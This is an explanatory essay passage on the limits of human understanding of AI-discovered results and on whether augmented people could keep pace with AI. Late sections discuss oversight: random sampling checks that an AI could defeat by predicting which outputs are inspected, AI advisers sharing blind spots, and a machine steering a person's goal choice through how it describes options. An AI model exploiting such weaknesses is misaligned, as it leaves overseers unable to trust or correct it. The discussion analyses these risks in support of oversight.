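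The compression theorem also applies to both people and machines. Yampolskiy accepts that another AI would have the same trouble with the explanation, so the theorem doesn't identify anything that only machines could understand. If a network refused a loan because of a hundred small disadvantages with no pattern, "many small things counted against you" may be all there is to understand. Most of what people want machines to explain, such as proofs and laws of nature, does have patterns.

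Yampolskiy suggests that concepts requiring an IQ above 250 would be beyond everyone, because nobody has ever scored that high. However, scores that high have no definite meaning, and no one has shown that understanding a concept requires a minimum IQ. He also points out that understanding an idea takes less intelligence than thinking of it, so people should be able to learn some things that only a machine could have discovered.

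Yampolskiy's most persuasive point is that a machine's explanation could be far too long for anyone to get through in a lifetime. He accepts that people with unlimited time might in theory be able to follow any explanation that a machine can.

### Questions that nobody can ask

McGinn described a mind that knows about a problem it can't solve. The physicist David Wolpert considers a more complete kind of ignorance, in which a mind can't even form the question. His essay *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?* (2022) is built around twelve questions about the limits of human thought. One of his examples is a paramecium, a single-celled organism that doesn't know the answer to any question. It also has no idea that questions exist, and perhaps people lack something equally basic.

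Wolpert suspects that language may limit what humans can understand. People can state all of their science and mathematics in finite strings of symbols, such as sentences and equations. Wolpert asks whether this shows how limited we are, rather than how powerful language is, as people usually assume. He also asks whether a different kind of mind could have a mathematics that no string of symbols could express.

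An obvious objection to Wolpert's suggestion is that it is empty. If nobody can say what people are missing, no observation could count against the claim that they are missing something, and the claim gives nobody a reason to do anything differently. A related objection, that anyone who talks about the unimaginable has already imagined it, is easier to answer. Someone can say that undiscovered insects probably exist without being able to describe one, and Wolpert likewise gives only a general description of what we might lack.

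The paramecium is a poor comparison for much the same reason as the dog. Unlike people, it has no language in which to describe its own limits. Finite strings of symbols are also less restrictive than they sound, since they can encode any digital picture, recording or computer program, and mathematicians use them to prove things about infinite sets. If there are things they can't express, present AI systems will miss them as well, because digital computers also store everything as finite strings. Wolpert thinks that AI or other aids to thought might eventually take us past our limits, but a machine would presumably need to work quite differently from current ones to escape this one.

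Wolpert's possibility can't be ruled out, but the only evidence for it is the comparison with other species. It is also irrelevant to most of what AI systems have found so far. For example, people understood the question behind the Riemann hypothesis long before a machine helped to answer it.

### Three meanings of "cannot understand"

Some of these disagreements come from conflating three claims: that no human could ever understand a certain thing, that no single human can, and that no human can in the time available.

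McGinn and Wolpert have in mind the claim that there are things no human could ever understand, which has the least support. The case for it consists mainly of comparisons with other animals and problems that are still unsolved, and nobody has given an agreed example. But Deutsch's arguments don't refute it, because they don't show that the power to explain has no limits.

There are probably already things that no single human can understand. According to Boudry and colleagues, no one scientist understands every detail of how physicists discovered the Higgs boson particle in 2012, but the scientific community does. This is possible because different people can understand different parts of the work. A physicist can understand why a bump in the data is a sign of a new particle while leaving the magnets to a colleague. Dividing the work would be less effective for a result that depended on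 eight inseparable ideas, because eight people could learn one each and still nobody would see how the ideas fitted together.

Augmentation that let someone learn faster or live longer could help them master more of the parts, which might be enough for a discovery like the Higgs boson. For the eight ideas, a person would need a larger working memory.

Some things are certainly beyond any human in the time available. The paragraph that would take 420,000 working years to compute by hand is an extreme case, and a proof that takes twelve working years to read is a more realistic one. Extra time may not be enough if circumstances change before people finish. *At the Frontier of Knowledge* (2010) points out that people sometimes need to solve a problem to preserve the conditions that let them solve problems at all. If they are too slow, they may never solve it. Faster thinking would help directly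 with this kind of limit, and so would better explanations, which often help a reader more than extra speed does.

Faster thinking would not overcome true cognitive closure. An emulation of a human brain that ran a thousand times faster would only reach the same limits sooner. McGinn defines closure in relation to a kind of mind, so overcoming it would require changing how the mind forms concepts, and the result might no longer be a human mind in his sense. Such a change would be difficult to design because the designers would also lack the missing concept, unless the designer were a machine that already had it.

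## Which limits bind every reasoner, machines included?

Unlike cognitive closure, the limits set by logic, mathematics and physics apply to both humans and machines, but people often cite them as if they favoured one side.

### Statements that no fixed rules can settle

Axioms are the statements that a mathematical system takes as its starting points. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that if a system's axioms are consistent (they never lead to a contradiction), strong enough for basic arithmetic, and usable by a machine to check proofs, then there is a statement about whole numbers that nobody can prove or disprove from them.

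Gödel showed how to construct such a statement, G, which amounts to "nobody can prove G from these axioms". If someone proved G from them, the axioms would contradict themselves. So if the axioms are consistent, nobody can prove G from them, and G is true.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* points out that this doesn't make G unprovable in every sense. Anyone can add G as an axiom and prove it in one line, though the enlarged system will have a new unprovable statement. Mathematicians also have better ways to go beyond a set of axioms. For example, nobody can prove Goodstein's theorem, that certain sequences of whole numbers always end at zero, from the standard axioms of arithmetic, but Reuben Goodstein proved it in 1944 with stronger methods.

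In 1936 Alan Turing proved a related result, that no program can predict, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. For example, a program that tries whole numbers x and y until it finds a pair that fits x² + y² = 2 soon stops at 1 and 1. The same search for x² + y² = 3 runs forever, because the only squares small enough are 0 and 1, and no two of them add up to 3. If a predictor worked for every program, someone could write a program that ran the predictor on itself and then did the opposite of what was predicted. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that, similarly, no single method can tell for every equation whether it has a solution in whole numbers.

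These results rule out any method that always works, but a particular question may still be easy. A machine could settle far more equations than all human mathematicians combined and still leave some unsettled.

The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that Gödel's theorem gives people a permanent advantage, and the physicist Roger Penrose later revived the idea. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* sets out the reasoning, which is roughly this:

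1. A machine that produces theorems follows fixed rules, so it can produce only what follows from some set of axioms.
2. If those axioms are consistent, the machine can never produce their statement G.
3. A person can see that G is true.
4. Therefore a person can do something that the machine can't.

The standard reply, which goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, is that a person can see only that if the axioms are consistent, then G is true. The machine can prove that too. To conclude that G is true, the person would also have to know that the axioms are consistent, and even great logicians can be wrong about this. According to *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* (2026), Gödel's axioms for a proof that God exists contained a contradiction that nobody had noticed until an automated prover found it.

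The philosopher C. H. Whiteley used a similar trick against Lucas with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula". Everyone else can see that the sentence is true, and Lucas can't assert it without contradicting himself, but we wouldn't conclude that everyone else is cleverer than Lucas.

Most philosophers and logicians think Lucas's argument fails. Its failure gives machines no advantage either, because they have no general way to establish their own consistency.

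### Searches that double

In the knapsack problem that Bowman's participants tried, the player looks for the most valuable load that a bag can carry. Each item is either in or out, so each extra item doubles the number of possible loads. The table shows how many items someone could handle in an hour by trying every load.

| Searcher | Loads tried in an hour | Items |
|---|---|---|
| Person, one load every ten seconds | 360 | 8 |
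| Computer, a million loads a second | 3.6 billion | 31 |
| Computer a million times faster | 3,600 trillion | 51 |

The faster computer can handle only 20 more items, because each added item doubles the number of possible loads, and 20 doublings multiply it by about a million (2²⁰ = 1,048,576). With 300 items, there would be more possible loads than atoms in the observable universe.

Real problems often have a structure that makes it unnecessary to try everything. Suppose there are 50 items, each weighing a whole number of kilos, and the bag holds 10 kilos. A player can draw a table with a row for each item and a column for each size of bag from 1 to 10 kilos. Each entry is the highest value that fits in a bag of that size, using only the items considered so far. To fill in an entry, the player takes the better of two options:

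- Leave the new item out, and copy the entry directly above.
- Put it in, and add its value to the best value for the remaining space, which is also in the row above.

At ten seconds each, the 500 entries would take less than an hour and a half. A computer trying every load at a million a second would need 36 years. The computer could use the table too, but the example shows that a good method can matter much more than speed. If the weights are too awkward for this method, rounding the values slightly allows a similar one that quickly finds a load that is almost the best.

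Nobody knows how far such shortcuts extend. The P versus NP problem is whether answers that are quick to check, such as a completed sudoku, are always quick to find. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, report that most computer scientists think the answer is no. They add that even a proof that the answer is yes might not provide a method fast enough to use. The problem was still open in late November.

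The exponential time hypothesis held that, for a standard family of logic puzzles, even the best method must in the worst cases take some fixed number of times longer with each added variable. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, mentions that OpenAI and Anthropic have recently refuted it using AI. The doubling in the table therefore applies to trying every load, and a cleverer method may avoid it.

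The belief that AI confirmed concerns a quantity called the permanent, which can count the ways to give each person in a group a different job. Suppose there are two people, Ann and Ben, and two jobs. Let a and b be 1 or 0 depending on whether Ann can do the first and second jobs, and let c and d be the same for Ben. The number of ways to assign the jobs is ad + bc. Changing the plus to a minus gives the determinant, which mathematicians can calculate quickly for groups of any size. On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that calculating the permanent using only additions and multiplications takes a number of steps that grows faster than any fixed power of the group's size. This limit applies to AI systems too, even though they found the proofs.

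新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026) recounts a 1956 letter from Gödel to the mathematician John von Neumann about a machine that could find any proof of length n in about n or n² steps. Gödel wrote that such a machine could take over mathematicians' work on yes-or-no questions. AI systems now do a good deal of that work without any method guaranteed to be fast, probably because the theorems people care about are rarely the worst cases.

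### Things with no short description

The Kolmogorov complexity of something is the length of the shortest program that produces it. A string that repeats "01" half a million times has very low complexity, because a short program can print it. The first million digits of pi look random, but a short program can calculate them too. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have no description much shorter than the full list. Some truths therefore have no short explanation, as Yampolskiy argued.

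It is also impossible to write a program that works out the complexity of every string. If one existed, a second program could use it to go through all possible strings until it found one with a complexity above a billion bits, and then print that string. But the second program might be only a million bits long, which is a contradiction, because printing that string takes a program at least a thousand times longer.

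Finding a shorter description of a machine's result proves that the old one was longer than necessary, but failing to find one proves very little. The Riemann proof has already been shortened once, and it may be shortened again. In principle, Lean could check every shorter text to find the shortest version, but there are far too many to try.

The minimum length of a pattern's description is the same for people and machines, but they differ in how long a description they can use. If a real pattern took a hundred thousand pages to describe, a machine might be able to use the whole description at once, and no person could.

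### Proofs that shrink when concepts improve

The shortest proof of a statement depends on which concepts the prover may use. Ketland (2005), in *Some more curious inferences*, gives the example of 100 people who each live in exactly one of 99 houses. Anyone who can count will see that at least two of them must share a house, but Ketland estimates that a proof without numbers, sets or functions would probably take more than 100 million symbols.

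Gödel had announced a general result of this kind in 1936. Suppose the shortest proof of a statement has length k in one system of logic and length l in the next stronger one. For any rule g that a computer could calculate, there are infinitely many statements for which:

k > g(l)

For example, if g(l) is 2^l, some theorem with a proof of length 100 in the stronger system has no proof shorter than about 10^30 in the weaker one.

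The philosopher George Boolos published a vivid example in 1987, in "A Curious Inference". It uses a function that grows extremely fast:

f(1, x) = 2x

f(n, 1) = 2

f(n + 1, x + 1) = f(n, f(n + 1, x))

Under these rules, f(2, 4) is 16 and f(3, 4) is 65,536. The value of f(4, 4) is 2 to the power of 2 to the power of 2 and so on, in a stack of 65,536 twos, and f(5, 5) is far larger.

In an endless row of dominoes, the first one falls, and whenever one falls, so does the next. Boolos's inference amounts to concluding that domino number f(5, 5) falls. This is obvious to us but very hard to prove in first-order logic, which can make statements about all dominoes but not about all properties. In *Boolos's Curious Inference in Isabelle/HOL*, Ketland (2025) explains that, roughly speaking, the proof has to go from each domino to the next. Boolos showed that the proof needs at least f(4, 4) symbols,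 too many for "any actual or conceivable creature or device" to write down.

Second-order logic can also make statements about all properties, and this allows a much shorter proof:

1. Call a property *inductive* if 1 has it and it always passes from one number to the next. Call a number *reachable* if it has every inductive property.
2. The number 1 is reachable, and so is the number after any reachable one. So 5 is reachable.
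3. If x and y are both reachable, so is f(x, y). Most of the work goes into proving this.
4. So f(5, 5) is reachable. Falling is an inductive property, so domino number f(5, 5) falls.

The full version fills less than a page.

No one could get through the long proof, however fast they thought, but a student who learns what "inductive" means can follow the short one. The length of a machine's proof is therefore weak evidence that its result is beyond human understanding, because a new concept might shorten the proof enormously.

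But someone has to find the concept. Benzmüller and Kerber, in *A Lost Proof*, remark that a person who doesn't know about induction has "almost no chance to invent the trick", and they thought automating Boolos's proof was very far out of reach. Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and colleagues (2022), in *Who Finds the Short Proof?*, later tried it with several automated provers, which failed without help. When the researchers supplied two definitions, one of them for "inductive", the provers found the intermediate steps on their own. Given a single definition that combined the two, one prover finished in a few milliseconds.

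Those provers search by fixed rules, but language models can also suggest definitions, so people are no longer the only source of new concepts. A person who wants to understand a result that uses a new concept still has to learn that concept, which may take years if it builds on others. No single set of concepts will be enough for every proof, because Gödel's result applies again at each stronger level of logic. There are always more theorems whose proofs are extremely long until someone moves up another level.

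### Physical limits, and the room below them

Physics also limits what any reasoner can predict. In a chaotic system, tiny differences at the start grow until they change the outcome. Suppose an error in a weather forecast doubles every two days. Measuring the weather a million times more accurately would extend the forecast by only 40 days, the time an error takes to double 20 times. The gain would probably be smaller in practice, because the smallest errors grow faster. Even a superhuman forecaster could be unable to predict whether it will rain on a particular afternoon next year.

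Computation also has physical limits. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 30 centimetres in a billionth of a second, so the parts of a very large computer can't all respond to each other instantly. Erasing one bit at room temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, enough to erase about 7 billion trillion bits a second at that minimum. If each of the brain's 100 trillion connections erased one bit a second, the brain would be using about 70 million times the minimum energy. The comparison is crude, but it suggests that physics allows machines to outperform brains by a wide margin.

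The limits of logic also leave plenty of room for better reasoning. In October 2026 an OpenAI model proved that there are no Landau–Siegel zeros, a possible kind of exception to the generalized Riemann hypothesis. According to 新智元's *OpenAI破译数论百年悬案，揭开P≠NP重大线索！千禧年神题逼近了* (2026), the proof took eight pages, and mathematicians soon cut it to five. An expert can check a proof of that length in a few hours. Number theorists had looked for one for decades, and nothing in logic or physics prevented them from finding it before the model did.

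## Could augmented people keep pace with AI?

Physics leaves room for both brains and machines to improve, so whether people could keep pace depends partly on how fast each is improving.

### Two rates of improvement

The evaluator METR had staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks to assess whether AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR guesses that AI's help with the research explains about 80% of the acceleration.

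The estimate has weaknesses. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models, and that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers.

A second METR report, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), calculates that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before it receives any further training. The LessWrong user gw (2026) objects in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, so the faster fall may be two years of delayed progress arriving at once. If so, progress should slow again.

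AI also seems less capable in everyday work than on tests. METR's best-known chart showed that the length of tasks models can complete was doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds that extrapolating from the chart gives task lengths 33 times those that OpenAI's models reliably manage inside the company. At one doubling every four months, a factor of 33 corresponds to a delay of about 20 months. Naam adds that the difference is growing, so progress on real work must be slower than the chart suggests.

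Human brains are improving far more slowly than either side of this dispute claims AI is. Neuralink's best cursor speed rose by about a fifth in two years, and at that rate it would take eight years to double. A child born from an embryo chosen this month would probably finish a PhD in the early 2050s. One commenter on *We have to Upgrade* thinks that even if scientists could already make chimpanzees much smarter, they would need about 15 years to adapt the method and test it on people. AI might help scientists design an implant in a week, but it couldn't shorten a five-year safety study.

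Yudkowsky and Soares compare augmented people to cyborg horses. Engineers could in principle build a horse that keeps up with a racing car, but they would have built the car long before. The available evidence supports this view, because even if AI's recent acceleration turned out to be an illusion, AI was already improving much faster than any method of augmentation.

### When part of the work must pass through a person

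People might not have to improve as fast as AI if they worked with it. But a person who does even a small part of a job can limit the speed of the whole, as the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out about computer components in 1967. Let p be the share of the work that a person has to do. If the person becomes P times faster and machines do the rest M times faster, then:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (p/P + (1 − p)/M)

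Suppose a bridge takes 100 hours to design, and machines can do everything except the five hours an engineer spends reviewing the plans. Even if the machines finished their part instantly, the job would still take five hours, so it could be at most 20 times faster. If an implant made the engineer twice as fast, the review would take two and a half hours, and the maximum speedup would rise to 40 times.

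| Speed of the machines | Speed-up with an ordinary engineer | Speed-up with an engineer twice as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 6.9 | 8.3 |
| 100 times | 16.8 | 29 |
| 1,000 times | 19.6 | 38.5 |
| Unlimited | 20 | 40 |

In the third row, a rival firm that also left the review to machines would work 1,000 times faster, or about 26 times as fast as the firm with the augmented engineer. Of the proposed methods of augmentation, only emulation might close a gap that large. An emulated engineer who thought a thousand times faster would raise the limit to 20,000 times.

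The firm could also reach 40 by handing half of the review to the machines, which would be cheaper than operating on the engineer. It could then hand over half of the remaining review. Competition on speed therefore gives firms more reason to remove people from the work than to augment them.

Amdahl's law also applies to AI companies. If AI had made some of Anthropic's research instantaneous and the research as a whole now ran twice as fast, half of the original work would still run at its old speed. That half might include experiments that take weeks and decisions that people make. But according to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

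### Teams of people and machines

The calculation covers only time. Waiting five hours for the engineer might be worthwhile if the engineer made the bridge safer, so it also matters whether people still improve the results of machines that outperform them.

In 1998, a year after losing to the computer Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov introduced chess matches in which each player could consult a program. A person and a program playing together are often called a centaur. In 2005 two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won a tournament against teams that included grandmasters. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026) notes Kasparov's conclusion that skill in managing several programs could make up for weaker chess. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh, 2024) reports that between 2005 and 2008 centaurs outperformed both the best people and the best programs.

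The advantage did not last. According to Marginal Revolution's *"Centaur chess" is now run by computers* (2024), for years chess programs have been too strong for human help to make sense. Programs still differ in their strengths, but another program now chooses between them.

In *Do humans still provide value in correspondence chess*, a former highly ranked player says that people can still find mistakes in opening books and lead their opponents into them. This seldom seems to work at the top level. In the correspondence world championship final that began in 2022, the first 126 games to finish were all draws. The draws don't prove that the players contributed nothing, because two perfect players might also draw every game.

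Another commenter on *We have to Upgrade* mentions "cyborg periods". In each field, people are better than AI at first. Then comes a cyborg period, when people with AI are better than AI alone, and finally AI does best by itself. In chess, the cyborg period lasted at least a decade after Deep Blue's victory. It could be much shorter in a field where AI is improving faster.

Experiments outside chess show a similar pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of the two alone. The combination did 0.46 better than the person alone when the person was stronger than the AI, but 0.54 worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger.

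One set of experiments used the same AI accuracy and the same pool of participants for different tasks. The last column below is an additional calculation of how often the pair would be right if they always knew whether to believe the person or the AI, assuming the two make mistakes independently.

| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Together | With perfect choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying photographs of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% | 95% |
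| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% | 88% |

In both tasks, people had knowledge the AI lacked. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who were good at the bird task could also tell when to trust themselves, while people who were bad at spotting fake reviews overruled the AI at the wrong times.

Choosing between the AI's answer and one's own becomes harder as the AI improves. Suppose the AI is right 99% of the time on a yes-or-no question and the person 81% of the time. They will disagree in about 20% of cases, and the AI will be right in 96% of those disagreements. The person would have to identify the other 4%, and could easily do more harm than good by trying.

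*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out that these experiments mostly used simple classifiers, so their results may not apply to language models. But the same team found the same pattern with generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which draws on 420 papers. Human-AI combinations did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than whichever of the two did better alone. Results tended to be better when the person and the AI did different parts of the task. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so the exact figures may change.

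In some newer experiments, people did improve on the AI's results. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people who decided how much stock to order with advice from a language model did about 10% better than either could alone. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people working with GPT-4o beat the model alone, and they improved even on questions that it couldn't answer alone. But GPT-4o dates from 2024 and is much weaker than current models. The chess results suggest that even a real human contribution may disappear as the machines improve.

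### What augmentation would be for

Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that trying to keep pace is "doomed". They argue that if an implant let someone control ten computers at once, an AI could control a million, ten thousand times faster. They still want people to become smarter, because smarter people might find a way out of the danger they think AI poses. But they don't regard augmentation as a substitute for halting AI research.

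Carl Shulman, who writes about the future of AI, also expects that the available enhancements would let people keep up with human-level AI for a few weeks or months at most (*Comment on 'We have to upgrade'*, 2023). He thinks they would mainly be useful for helping people make better decisions early on, such as how to make the first very capable systems safe. Those decisions could still matter long after people had fallen behind.

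Shulman's argument makes timing important. Embryo selection would come too late to help with decisions in the next few years, and the methods healthy adults can use today offer only small gains. AI tools are available now, so they are probably the augmentation most likely to improve those decisions, provided they improve users' judgment as well as their writing speed.

Advocates of merging with AI are more ambitious. The inventor Ray Kurzweil expects tiny devices in the brain to connect people's thoughts to computers in the 2030s, and expects this to multiply human intelligence a millionfold by 2045. Musk wants a faster link to the brain for a similar reason. In their view, people wouldn't have to compete with machines because they would improve as the machines did.

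Shulman objects that the machine part would improve while the brain stayed much the same, until the merged person was basically an AI system. If the brain and the machine each did half of the thinking at first, and the machine's capacity then doubled every year, the brain would be doing about 0.1% of the thinking after ten years. Kurzweil accepts that the non-biological part will come to dominate, but he still considers the result human because he thinks reaching beyond our limits is what makes us human.

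A better reply is that the person could still choose the goals. The opening post of the *We have to Upgrade* discussion suggests that people might become "the amygdala of the neo-neo-cortex". The amygdala is a small part of the brain involved in fear and other emotions, and it influences what the much larger cortex works on. Choosing a goal also takes very little information. At ten bits a second, a person can pick one goal out of a million in about two seconds.

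However, choosing a good goal would be hard because the person would depend on the machine to describe the million options, and its descriptions could steer the choice. The comparison with the amygdala also assumes that the machine would obey. The amygdala and the cortex evolved together in bodies whose parts survived or died together, but an AI gets its goals from its training. A person could therefore direct a much more capable AI only if it had been trained to obey.

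The post recommends merging partly because its author doubts that people can keep AI's goals aligned with their own. But a person could safely direct the machine part of a merged mind only if someone had already solved that problem. Shulman similarly argues that it would be unwise to let an AI people don't trust read from and write to their brains through implants, while a helpful AI would understand ordinary speech very well. Defenders of merging can answer that they want greater ability, not just better communication. That is a good reason to merge with a trustworthy AI, but it doesn't reduce the danger of merging with an untrustworthy one.

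### Judging without competing

People who only want to judge AI's work, not compete with it, may need much less ability. A football referee can't play as well as the players, and most patients can choose a good surgeon without being able to operate.

Checking results is often the easiest kind of judging. Programs can check a formal proof, and a person can check other work by sampling it. If 5% of an AI's results contain a flaw, someone who carefully examines 59 results chosen at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one flawed result. This holds whether the AI produces ten thousand results or ten million, so the checker doesn't have to keep pace with it. But sampling works only if the checker can recognise a flaw and the AI can't predict which results will be examined. It can also easily miss rare disasters, because to have the same chance of finding a flaw that affects one result in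 a million, the checker would have to examine about three million.

Deciding whom to trust is harder. People usually rely on track records and second opinions, and they can do the same with AI. Suppose three AI systems each miss a certain kind of error 10% of the time. If they fail independently, all three will miss it only 0.1% of the time. If they learned from the same data and share a blind spot, all three may miss it together 10% of the time, in which case the second and third opinions don't help catch that error. A person can ask how the systems were trained and who profits from their advice without matching their ability, but also needs some independent evidence of how often they are wrong.

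Choosing goals depends least on speed, and people still have some advantage at it. Newsroom America reports that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments for METR. Training works best where a computer can check the answer, which it can't do for questions about what is worth wanting. People still need to understand roughly what a goal would lead to. A mayor who asks an AI to end traffic jams should be able to see that banning cars would achieve this, and decide whether that is what the city wants.

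People could fall far behind AI in performance and still be competent judges of much of what it does. They would lose that ability if the consequences of their choices became too complicated to explain to them, or if events moved too fast for them to intervene. Augmentation that improved understanding would help with the complexity, but dealing with the speed would require slowing the machines down.

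### If AI progress slows or stops

AI companies have begun to discuss limits on their own progress. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Each company would commit not to pass common limits, based on pretraining loss and other measurements, until it could better understand and monitor its models. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wants to work on shared measures but warns that loss has drawbacks. For example, it doesn't reflect what a model learns from reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining, so a model might become much more capable without crossing a limit.

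A slowdown would help people even without better implants. It would lengthen the period in which people and AI together do better than AI alone, and it would give experts time to absorb what AI has already produced, such as the 377 mathematical results that OpenAI released in October.

Delaying AI would also make slower forms of augmentation relevant. *We have to Upgrade*, a post from March 2023, guesses that people would lose control of AI in about six years, around 2029, and that a serious upgrade was about 15 years away, around 2038. One commenter, who left a PhD in neuroscience to work on AI safety, thought people would need closer to 20 years of delay, but that extending the delay would be easier than speeding up the research. Both sets of figures are guesses, but they show why someone can be pessimistic about keeping pace with AI and still support research on augmentation.

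If AI stopped improving, augmented people would have a fixed target. In time they might reason as well as today's models, though they probably wouldn't match them in speed or in the number of copies that can work at once. But a halt might be hard to maintain while research on the brain continued. Yudkowsky and Soares worry that if scientists began to decode how brains store thoughts, AI researchers might use the partial findings before anyone could finish an implant. Shulman sees a similar risk in brain emulation, because understanding a few of the brain's methods might be enough to build a new kind of AI. Governments that wanted to halt AI and augment people would therefore have to monitor some neuroscience too.
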